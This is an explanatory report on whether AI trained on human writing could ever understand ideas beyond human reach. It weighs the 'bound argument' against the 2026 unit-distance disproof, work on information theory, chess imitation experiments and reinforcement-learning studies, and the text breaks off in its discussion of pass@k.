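# Can an AI built from human ideas understand things that people never could?

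## The question and the argument behind it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn first from text that people wrote. Some now produce results that no person had produced before. Could such a system ever understand something that no person could have thought of, or that no person could follow even with the best explanation? One argument against this is that whatever the system comes to understand traces back to human ideas, so people could come to understand it too, given enough time. On this view, the system is faster than people, but its understanding is no deeper. This report calls this the bound argument.

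A result from May 2026 gives the question a concrete form. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. In the example from Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, nine points in a row give eight such pairs and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. Erdős showed that a grid with carefully chosen spacing does slightly better. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and that the number of pairs grows no faster than $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ is a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Most experts agreed for nearly 80 years. Then OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose models, not trained specifically for mathematics, had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, the model's construction gives at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where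 $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that $\delta$ can be 0.014. The construction replaces the grid with a much more elaborate lattice in many dimensions, then flattens it onto the plane. Its tools were well known to specialists in algebraic number theory, but hardly anyone expected them to be useful for this problem.

Nobody had thought of this proof, but most of the mathematicians who examined it believed that a person could have. In Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Arul Shankar credits AI models with "original ingenious ideas" and still calls this a very "human" proof. Thomas Bloom writes that a person would have needed a lot of time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove what Erdős believed, faith in generalising the old construction, and enough class field theory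 to finish the proof. Each of these was rare, and the combination rarer, but none is beyond a person. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard went further and told Scientific American that the experts who gathered to study the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one. She made that judgement after seeing the proof, however, and Jacob Tsimerman had looked briefly for a counterexample and failed.

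The unit-distance result fits the bound argument well, but it is a single result and perhaps a favorable one. The Riemann hypothesis, which AI proved in November 2026, is a harder case for the argument. In *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, Brumfiel (2026) asks whether anyone will ever understand the proof.

### How a current model is built

A language model starts as a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. In pretraining, the network predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it written by people and gathered from the internet. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report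 2026*, a survey by over 100 independent experts. Training forms whatever internal patterns help with prediction, without anyone writing them by hand. Each of these patterns is a machine concept, whether or not people have a matching idea.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Sometimes the score reflects which answers people prefer. For mathematics and programming, developers can use tasks with answers that a program can check, and they also train models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* links much of the recent progress in those subjects to such systems. Checked problems matter for the bound argument because they change the standard from matching what people wrote, as in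 pretraining, to being right. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model used a textbook method or one that no person ever wrote down.

### The bound argument, step by step

The bound argument has no standard statement. People tend to assert one half or the other while arguing about something else, so the version below is a reconstruction.

1. Everything such a system produces derives from ideas that people already had. (This is the origin premise.)
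2. People can, given enough time, understand whatever derives from ideas they understand. (This is the reach premise.)
3. So people can, given enough time, understand everything that such a system comes to understand, and the machine can be ahead of them only in time.

The conclusion follows only if "derives from" means the same thing in both premises, and its meaning can easily shift between them. In a loose sense, a result derives from human ideas if it would not exist without them. The origin premise is hard to deny in this sense, because the model would not exist without the text it was trained on. The reach premise needs a stronger sense, in which a person could get from the old ideas to the new one by a series of steps. A grandmaster's play may derive, in the loose sense, from the lessons of the parent who first explained how the pieces move, but the parent may still be unable to follow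 it.

### Knowing, understanding, speed and capacity

You can know when the next train arrives because somebody told you, but understanding usually takes more than being told. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. This person knows the cause but will still want to ask how the moon's pull makes the sea rise and fall. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict how changing one part will affect the others. Understanding, in the sense the bound argument needs, is grasping why something is so, well enough to explain it and use it in new cases.

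In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) imagine an extreme case of knowledge without understanding, an oracle that answers every question correctly but never gives a reason. People who relied on it would have a working vaccine, but no one could explain why it works. If advanced AI turned out like this, people could know everything the AI knew and the bound argument would still fail, because its conclusion is about understanding.

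People still disagree about whether machines understand anything at all. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, Beisbart (2026) says only that AlphaFold 2, a system that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, "perhaps" provides or possesses an understanding of how proteins fold. The definition above treats understanding as an ability and leaves aside whether being the machine feels like anything. That seems right, because people often feel they understand something, such as how a bicycle's pedals drive it forward, and turn out to be quite wrong.

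Speed is how fast a mind gets through steps that a slower mind could also take. A till adds up a shopping basket in an instant, but a customer with a pencil could get the same total by the same sort of sums. The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, says in TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022) that a chess computer can consider billions of possibilities where a human player manages a few hundred. At one a minute, without sleep, a person would need about 1,900 years to look at a billion. None of those possibilities would be strange to a chess player, but there would be far too many to get through.

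A mind's capacity is the range of ideas it can form and hold, however long it takes. A dog may ride the same train every morning for ten years without getting any closer to the idea of a timetable. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may lie beyond human brains, just as quantum theory lies beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch rejects this suggestion, as Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* recounts. According to the bound argument, the machine could be faster than people by any amount but could not exceed their capacity.

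### What it would mean for people to "reach" an idea

The word "can" in the reach premise could mean at least three things. The most demanding reading is that people could have discovered the idea unaided. Timothy Gowers, in the *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, proposes a way to measure how hard a discovery is to reach. He supposes a book of hints that gives short codes to common advice, such as "look for a counterexample". The measure is based on the shortest string of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. An expert with no hints could try every possible string, so the difficulty of a proof whose hints take up $k$ bits is something like $2^k + t$, where $t$ is the time needed to work out the proof once the expert has the hints. Gowers's impression was that the unit-distance proof needed only a fairly short string.

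Under the formula, "given enough time" can mean an impractically long time. Twenty bits of hints mean about a million strings to try. Sixty bits would take about 37 billion years at one try per second, more than twice the age of the universe. Time can replace hints only if the experts can understand every hint in the book, so the formula doesn't cover ideas that no hint could convey to them.

A weaker claim is that people could understand the idea when taught. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes understanding an idea from discovering it. It notes that existing research communities would be unlikely to produce some scientific hypotheses that people can understand once they are stated. It contrasts these with a stronger possibility, that a language model uses distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Even that falls slightly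 short of an alien concept, which people could not come to understand even with the best possible explanation. People can acquire concepts they lack, as they did with the gene after lacking it for most of history.

Under the weakest claim, people may use tools or change their brains. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that these two kinds of help are very different. Pencil and paper helped Einstein because the important points ended up back in his head. New hardware that gradually merged with a brain might let its owner understand anything, but the later self might not be able to explain the result to the earlier one. The commenter compares this with explaining the uses of group theory in semiconductor physics to a child in kindergarten, who could learn to manipulate the symbols but would have no idea why.

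How interesting the bound argument is depends heavily on which of these it uses. If people must be able to discover everything unaided, ordinary bad luck and lack of interest already put the conclusion in doubt. If any alteration to the brain is allowed, the conclusion is nearly empty, since a brain that has changed enough is a different kind of mind. The claim worth arguing over is about what people could be taught with the help of paper, computers and other outside tools.

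"People" could also mean either every individual or humanity as a whole. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch whether everyone can explain whatever the smartest people can, and pointed out that between 21 and 24 percent of Americans fall into the lowest band of a national literacy survey, where adults struggle to total a bank deposit slip. Someone who doubts that every individual could master quantum computing may still think that humanity could master anything, given centuries. Unlike an individual, humanity can divide the work and pass on concepts, so students now learn calculus, which took some of the best minds of the seventeenth century to invent.

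The bound argument is much more plausible about humanity than about any one person, but applying it to humanity raises the question of what it means for a group to understand something. Heidari and Mohseni accept that a group can understand something that no single member fully grasps, provided that the grasp is spread across its members. They also relay a warning that a group's understanding is empty if no member needs to grasp anything. If a thousand readers each check one page of a proof, together they establish that it is correct, but it does not follow that they, or humanity, understand why the theorem is true.

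### Four positions on the two premises

The origin premise and the reach premise are independent. A person can hold either without the other.

| | Accept the reach premise | Reject the reach premise |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept the origin premise** | The bound argument goes through. People can catch up with everything the machine understands. | The machine works only with human ideas, but some of what follows from them is too long or too tangled for people. |
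| **Reject the origin premise** | People can follow wherever their own ideas lead. The machine may have others, and the argument is silent about those. | The machine may have ideas of its own, and people may be unable to follow even some that grew out of theirs. |

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* is the clearest example of accepting both premises. According to the post, people can create and grasp new explanations without limit, while language models remix their training text. Similarly, Deutsch told TNO in 2022 that the AI of that time might derive new implications, but only from knowledge that people had put in. Deutsch keeps only the reach premise for a future machine with general intelligence. In Deutsch's view, such a machine would create its own explanations, and people could follow them because people are "universal explainers",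 minds that can understand anything that can be explained.

Accepting only the origin premise is a less familiar position, but it is easy to construct. Another commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues that finite memory limits which theories a person can entertain. The commenter takes no side on where machine ideas come from, but the objection would be just as strong if all those ideas came from people.

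*A Future Artificial Intelligence May Attain Concepts Unknown To Mankind* (2024) rejects both premises. This short essay discusses the prospect that an AI exploring the universe for itself will form concepts it could never communicate to us. The philosopher Colin McGinn's term for the human side of this problem is cognitive closure, which means that a kind of mind cannot form the concepts some truth requires. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, denies that learning from people sets any ceiling. That counts against the origin premise but leaves open what people could follow afterwards.

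Deutsch's version of the reach premise is much stronger than the one in the numbered argument, which covers only what derives from ideas people understand. If people can understand anything that can be explained, the argument no longer needs the origin premise. Understanding something includes being able to explain it, so people could understand whatever the machine understands, wherever the idea came from. The argument needs the origin premise only on a more modest view of human minds, which holds that people can understand whatever derives from their own ideas but makes no claim about other ideas. Showing that the origin premise is false would therefore not be enough to show that a machine could understand what people never could. That would take an idea that the machine can explain and people cannot grasp, and a single such idea would refute Deutsch's version.

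## The case that machine understanding comes from human ideas

The origin premise is about a century older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", and that its purpose was to help people use what they already knew.

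Lovelace thought that the engine's procedure had to come from people, but that its results could be new to everyone. Elsewhere in the notes she pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out, provided that people knew which operations to perform. She also imagined making up a series arbitrarily and letting the engine find results that nobody would otherwise have thought to look for, though she considered this little more than an amusement.

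The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave the best-known reply. He answered the objection that a machine can never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work "was not simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". He answered the objection that a machine can never take people by surprise by saying that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. Surprise is weak evidence of originality, since a tossed coin can surprise people too. But Turing also thought the objection about surprise rested on the false assumption that a mind that learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. He wrote that people who assume this see "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences".

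Programmers don't give a language model the kind of orders Lovelace had in mind, because the patterns behind its answers form during training. Modern defenders of the origin premise therefore usually point to the text the model learned from.

### Large models as cultural technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) groups large models with writing, print, libraries and internet search, which all let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants and millions of other letter writers, as well as the workers who rated the model's answers. People perceive a changing world, act on it and revise their ideas about it, whereas a large model reorganises what they wrote down. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025),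 one of the paper's four authors, describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) argues that people who expect large models to grow into agents with motives of their own have put them in the wrong category.

The comparison explains a lot about how a model trained on text can be so useful without having observed anything directly. It gives less support to the idea that such a model can hold only what people already thought, because a cultural technology can also carry things that nobody has ever thought. Farrell and colleagues also compare large models to markets. The price of copper sums up what thousands of miners, builders and traders know about their own affairs, though none of them knows all of it. They write that summaries like this "both depend on and go beyond the knowledge" of individuals.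 They also suggest that people could use large models to find patterns in the written record that no individual could see.

Farrell and colleagues can accept this, because on their view the technology carries knowledge without understanding it, as a price carries information about copper mining. The bound argument's conclusion that machines could never understand more than people would then be true, but only because machines would understand nothing. But if understanding is an ability, classifying a model with libraries and markets does not settle whether the model has it, and someone has to test it. Farrell and colleagues also wrote in 2025 that large models have no conception of truth and falsity and simply sample and generate text. That description fits pretraining better than it fits the later training on problems with checkable answers. Farrell and colleagues saw no reason in principle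 why an artificial system could not find truths for itself one day, though they thought existing systems were very far from doing so.

In *Universities Need to be Bolder*, the literary scholar Hollis Robbins (2026) makes a related complaint, that language models "look up, they do not look". Robbins points out that people had already posed the mathematical problems that AI solved. When asked for something that nobody was looking for, Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 suggested studying the fibres in centuries-old rag paper for evidence of trade routes, which turned out to be an old question. Robbins is right that a person posed the unit-distance question, but that person did not supply the answer. A system could be poor at choosing questions and still find answers that people never had.

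### What experts know but do not write down

OpenAI reported that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Days later, in September 2026, the sociologist Harry Collins argued in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that success in mathematics would not carry over to science at large. Collins thinks that human intelligence belongs to groups, though people look for it in individual brains. Nobody spoke English before there was a group of English speakers, and no single speaker controls how the language changes. Scientists at the frontier similarly need a community that can invent new language for problems nobody foresaw. In his view, an AI system that takes no part in such a community can never make a genuine scientific discovery.

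Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that language models miss the earliest stage of new science because they learn from writing. New science begins with talk inside small groups of experts who trust one another, and only some of it reaches papers and textbooks, after much argument. Even when a new idea reaches print, it is at first a tiny part of the written record, so a system that relies on statistical patterns in that record will tend to give it little weight.

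Collins and Thorne give the example of an early type of carbon dioxide laser. Many scientists tried to build one from circuit diagrams, but they had no way to guess from the diagrams that the position of the capacitor mattered. They naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Builders who had spent time with a group whose laser worked were likely to mount the capacitor as that group did, upside down in a frame just above the top electrode. This kept the connecting lead short and its inductance low, which the laser needed because inductance resists sudden changes in current. A builder could copy this arrangement without knowing why it worked, and the explanation became widely known later.

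This is a good reason to expect a model that has only read about a laboratory to lag behind the people who work there. It shows that the written record holds less than people know, but it sets no limit on what a reader could work out from that record. The argument also depends on what developers connect to the model. Collins and Thorne imagine placing a language model among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their conversation. They think such learning is possible, though they doubt it would be enough without a wider apprenticeship in physics, and they worry about models absorbing uncontrolled talk. Their flat prediction that the technology "is not going to exceed human understanding" goes further than the argument supports.

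Collins and Thorne also try to explain why models seem to get cleverer. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a deliberately simple variant of the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about a game show, and a year or so later language models got it right. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to new written discussion or corrections by hand, rather than to better reasoning. That may well be true of a puzzle people were discussing online, but it is a poor explanation of the unit-distance disproof, which no written discussion contained and few experts expected.

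Collins accepts that in a closed domain, where the data are clean or the rules are fixed, a computer can make discoveries that people have not made, including some that people cannot make because they lack "the endurance, the speed or the calculating power". Such domains include chess, Go, mathematical problems and protein folding. But Collins thinks machines cannot decide what belongs in the domain to begin with. In the 1980s, people claimed that a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but the program received data that already fitted the laws. Kepler had to work out which observations to trust and what to look for in them.

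The concession is broad, but it weakens the bound argument less than it seems to. Endurance and calculating power, like speed, mostly help a machine get through more steps, so it could beat people in these ways without understanding more deeply. It is also unclear how closed mathematics is. The rules for checking a proof are fixed, but mathematicians sometimes make progress by defining something new, such as the idea of a group, and this looks very much like inventing new language. The unit-distance proof doesn't settle whether machines can do the same, because its main tools were already familiar to specialists. A machine introducing a concept that mathematicians then found they needed would be stronger evidence against Collins.

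### Recombining and explaining

Followers of David Deutsch think language models only remix old text and cannot create new explanations. They point out that Darwin arrived at his theory of evolution by guessing at an explanation and then testing it, not by deriving it from measurements of beaks. They add that models have no curiosity and no problems of their own to solve, and that making the models larger will not change this. The argument depends on Deutsch's theory of what makes human minds special.

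The two activities are hard to tell apart. Darwin's explanation drew on what animal breeders knew and on Thomas Malthus's essay about populations outgrowing their food supply, so a critic could dismiss it as a recombination of the two. The unit-distance proof likewise applied tools from one branch of mathematics to a problem in another, yet the mathematician Arul Shankar saw original and ingenious ideas in work of this kind. If both count as "recombining", the word does not mark a limit on understanding. Anyone who applies it only to the machine's work needs to explain what Darwin did that the machine didn't.

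In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy separates three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds general patterns in many examples, deduction works out what follows from given premises, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. He thinks that language models are good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but that their structure prevents them from doing the kind of abduction that scientific invention needs.

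Zahavy's test case is Einstein's general theory of relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity fit almost every observation. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had hardly any error to reduce. Einstein started instead from a thought experiment, which suggested that acceleration mimics gravity. Zahavy accepts that a current language model, given Einstein's physical assumptions, could plausibly derive the rest of the theory, but he thinks it could not choose those assumptions itself.

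This claim is more precise and more useful than the complaint about recombination because it identifies a step that researchers could look for. The evidence for it is still one historical episode, with no experiment on a model. Zahavy also says that Einstein's search began partly from a conflict between two existing theories, and that a model searching the scientific literature could plausibly find such a conflict. As a remedy, he proposes a system that can simulate the physical world and ground its symbols in that simulation. If that worked, the limit would apply to current language models, but a machine built from human ideas could get past it.

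### The information-theoretic version

The mathematical form of the origin premise relies on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let $W$ be the world, $D$ the text that people wrote about it, and $M$ a model trained on that text. The mutual information $I(W;D)$ measures, in bits, how much seeing $D$ reduces uncertainty about $W$ on average. If the world affects the model only through the text, then

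$$I(W;M) \le I(W;D).$$

For example, suppose a fair coin lands out of sight and a witness who is right nine times in ten reports the result. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the coin. If someone translates the report, summarises it or trains a neural network on it, the output will still carry at most 0.53 bits about how the coin landed. Similarly, processing human writing cannot extract more information about the world than the writing carries.

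The theorem is correct, but it does not establish the origin premise, partly because the theorem is about text and the premise is about ideas. Suppose that during a plague a thousand parish clerks each record the burials in their own parish. Together, their registers show the route the disease took across the country, though none of the clerks knew it. A model trained on the registers could learn the route without violating the inequality, so it would have derived from human writing something that was never anyone's idea.

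The inequality also applies only if all of the model's information about the world comes from the text. A model that learns by trying things and getting feedback may have another source.

The number 1,022,117 is the product of two primes, 1009 and 1013. No other pair of primes gives that product, so anyone who has it already has all the information about its factors, in the sense of Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948. Yet a person who looked for the factors by dividing by each prime in turn would not find one until the 169th prime. They would then have learned something, and could answer questions that they could not answer before. With primes of 300 digits each, a computer can do the multiplication in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the factors from the product with today's computers. Shannon's measure treats all these cases alike because it ignores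 the work needed to get from one thing to another, which is a mathematical form of Turing's fallacy.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes the work into account. They imagine an observer who has to describe some data $X$ using a program $P$ that must finish within a time limit $T$. The program assigns a probability to each possible version of the data. The full description then has two parts: the length of the program, $|P|$, and the bits needed to spell out the actual data with the help of the program's predictions. The best program makes the expected total as short as possible:

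$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of programs that meet the time limit. The length of the best program, $|P^*|$, is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure this observer can find. The remaining bits look random to the observer, even if someone with more time could predict them. By this measure, a computation can create information for an observer with limited time, even though it adds none in Shannon's sense.

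Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict how a random row of 64 cells, each on or off, would look after 48 applications of a simple rule. The rule updates each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. Rule 30's output looked random to them, and they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving as training went on, and the measured epiplexity was high. Each of the 256 rules of this type can be specified in eight bits, so how much the models could learn depended on what a rule did when it ran rather than on its length.

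Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether a model can learn only what went into its data. A program generated sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight, using a table of the probabilities that each symbol would follow each other symbol. The model saw only part of the table. To predict well, it had to learn to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence so far, and it did. The program that wrote the sequences never estimated anything, because it had the whole table. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery. The author can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, but a reader has to work out who it is from the clues. In the same way, a model that learns to predict human writing may need skills that the writers did not use to write it.

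These experiments do not show a machine understanding something that people cannot. People understand the rules and the tables, and Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee that what a model learns will help with any particular task. The experiments do undermine the inference that, because a model learned only from certain data, it has nothing that was missing from the process behind the data.

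A defender of the bound argument could reply that the gap exists only because of the time limit. Anyone with unlimited time could factor the number or run the rule, and the argument includes the condition "given enough time". This reply is fair, but it relies on the reach premise, that people could turn unlimited time into understanding, so information theory no longer supports the argument independently.

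### From "derived from" to "contained in"

General relativity, Zahavy's example of what machines cannot do, also shows that a theory can be derived from existing ideas without being contained in them. Einstein built it from other people's ideas, including Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism, Ernst Mach's criticism of Newtonian motion, and a mathematics of curved space that Marcel Grossmann helped him master. In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann found the right way to measure the curvature of space and time, and very nearly the right equations. They rejected both because they wrongly thought the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak. Einstein needed two more years to find the mistake. As Zahavy tells it, Einstein was better placed than anyone to find the theory and had almost all the ideas he needed, but he still did not understand the theory they led to.

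A discovery can derive from earlier ideas without being contained in them. Einstein drew on earlier physics, but physicists did not understand general relativity before he discovered it. The same is true of any discovery by someone who once had a teacher. In this loose sense of "derived", the origin premise does not set machines apart from people. Turing already raised this objection in his remark about the seed planted by teaching, and no modern version of the argument really overcomes it.

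Farrell and colleagues, Collins and Zahavy all say that people learn from the world as well as from each other, while a language model has only what people wrote. This difference matters a great deal for building lasers. It matters much less in mathematics, where people too can reach new knowledge by reasoning from axioms, without making new observations. The difference is also in what a system has access to, which its developers can change.

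The bound argument requires that a person could take and understand every step from the old ideas to the new one. The human origin of the training text doesn't guarantee this either. A chain of reasoning that starts from Euclid's axioms and runs for a billion lines also derives from human ideas, but that is no reason to think anybody could understand its conclusion.

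## The case that learning from people sets no ceiling

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, although none of its builders could have. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that the machine did some of what its builders did when they played, such as considering how a game might continue, but much faster and more accurately. Their skill at chess did not limit how well it could play. But Deep Blue's advantage was mostly speed, which the bound argument allows.

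A learner can also outperform its teachers by averaging out their errors, combining different teachers' skills, searching for answers it can check, or gathering data the teachers never had. These methods differ in whether they also produce ideas that the teachers lacked.

### Averaging out errors

Suppose that 101 judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, which happens with probability

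$$\sum_{j=51}^{101}\binom{101}{j}\,0.6^{\,j}\,0.4^{\,101-j}\approx 0.98.$$

The vote is right about 98 percent of the time, though no single judge is right more than 60 percent of the time. This accuracy depends on the judges making different mistakes. If they had all learned the same error from the same textbook, they would be wrong together, and the vote would be no better than any one of them.

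Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a model that only imitates people can benefit in this way. They trained small language models on written records of games from the chess website Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character of each record, without being told the rules or shown a board. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third from players rated up to 1500, where a higher rating means a stronger player. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths.

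The results depended on a setting called the sampling temperature. A language model assigns a probability $p_i$ to each possible continuation $i$. At temperature $\tau$, it chooses continuation $i$ with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, the model makes each move about as often as the players did, blunders included. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a perfect imitator at this temperature cannot beat the best of its sources, because its average score is the average of theirs. Lower temperatures favour the most likely moves, so a low temperature works like a vote among the players. If 40 percent of players find the best move in a position and the rest divide equally among six blunders, the imitator finds the best move 40 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, about 73 percent of the time at 0.5, and almost always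 near zero.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about a 1500 level. Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the model that learned from the weaker players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

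The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the games it learned from were too alike, and they found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating cap rose. Random mistakes may explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they do not explain the gap between 1500 and 2000, and a vote cannot remove weaknesses that most of the voters share.

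Averaging improved these models' results without adding new ideas, since it selected moves that many players already favoured. Zhang and colleagues warn that their experiment is no evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not devise. Good amateurs are also rated well above 1500, so plenty of people could explain what the models were doing right.

### Combining what no one person knows

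*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used a large set of made-up facts about fictional people and places. Simulated experts each wrote about the parts they believed they knew. In one experiment, each expert was right about only a fifth of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model that learned from 100 such experts still answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. The experts' false beliefs were spread across many different wrong answers, so even a small amount of agreement on the right answer was enough to outweigh them.

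Voting fails when most people share a misconception, as they often do about law or medicine. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. In simulations where each expert knew as little as 1 percent of the facts but kept mostly to those facts, a model that learned from enough experts answered almost every question correctly. Similarly, one chatbot can discuss both cryptography and Dostoevsky more competently than most people can discuss either, because it learned from text by specialists, who write most of what there is to read about their subjects.

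Abreu and colleagues also tried questions that none of their experts could answer. If one expert knows which town a composer comes from and another knows who governs that town, neither can say who governs the composer's home town. Models that had to answer such questions in one step got 34 percent right, compared with 20 percent for simple guessing methods. Rewording the facts in varied ways raised the models' score to 37 percent. When models could write out the intermediate step, naming the town before the governor, they got more than 60 percent right.

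These answers were new in that none of the experts knew them, but they were not deep, because anyone who heard both facts could quickly combine them. The most important case for the bound argument is "skill discovery", in which a model acquires an ability that none of its sources had. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover this case.

Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* describes a theory by Sanjeev Arora of Princeton and Anirudh Goyal of Google DeepMind that predicts larger models can use more skills at once, including in combinations missing from their training text. Their team tested this by asking models to write a few sentences on a random topic using several randomly chosen skills. Asked to write about duelling, GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, used a metaphor, some everyday physics, a statistical inference and a self-serving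 excuse. It managed six skills at once about 10 to 15 percent of the time. There are more than a quadrillion ways to choose six skills from a list of 1,000, so GPT-4 cannot have read an example of each.

This is good evidence that language models do more than copy, but anyone could have understood the sentences about duelling. Whether a combination counts as a new idea depends on its parts. The unit-distance disproof was far more ingenious, but mathematicians could follow it too, because they already knew the parts it combined.

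### Predicting what the writers did not know

Averaging and combining both start from things that some of the writers knew. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that predicting text can also require knowledge that none of them had. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, on the website for their book, gives the example of a medical report that is about to state the level of ammonia in a confused patient's blood. The doctor who wrote the report only had to copy down a measurement, but a model has the harder task of guessing it from the symptoms. Suppose the model gives "elevated" a probability of 70 percent and "normal" 20 percent, and the next word is "normal". Training then adjusts the weights slightly to strengthen whatever had favoured "normal". Over many reports, this rewards knowledge of medicine, including any that the doctors lacked.

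Their other example comes from astronomy. In the late 1500s Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets but never found the laws that governed them. Johannes Kepler later used Brahe's records to discover that the planets move in ellipses. If a model had to predict each position of Mars in Brahe's journal before reading it, training would strengthen any internal pattern that captured how Mars really moves, even though Brahe had no such pattern for the model to imitate. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more generally that training reinforces whatever works, whether or not it came from people.

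Yudkowsky and Soares are right that predicting text can require more than its writers knew, because people constantly write down things they cannot explain. But a model might make those predictions without finding the explanation. Ancient astronomers predicted the planets fairly well by adding circles to circles, without Kepler's ellipses or Newton's gravity, and a model could do much the same with millions of small corrections. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* reports on an experiment close to the Brahe example, in which researchers trained a model to predict orbits and then examined what it had learned. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a note that models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Such a model could predict the motion of Mars better than Brahe did without understanding why Mars moves that way.

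When Yudkowsky and Soares drafted the argument in early 2025, they thought language models were "not quite there yet" at exceeding their teachers. AI has since settled mathematical questions that human experts had failed to answer for generations. But those models had more than pretraining to draw on, so their results don't show what prediction can do by itself.

### Searching for answers that can be checked

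A learner that can check its own answers can improve without a teacher who knows them, by trying things and repeating what works. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and it passed the best human players within three days. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes checking easy. Language models can be trained with the same method, called reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether it gives the models new abilities or only makes them quicker to find solutions they could already produce.

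Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Their measure, pass@$k$, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

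$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$, the chance of success on a single attempt, is 1 percent, a model has a 72 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and is almost certain to do so in 1,024.

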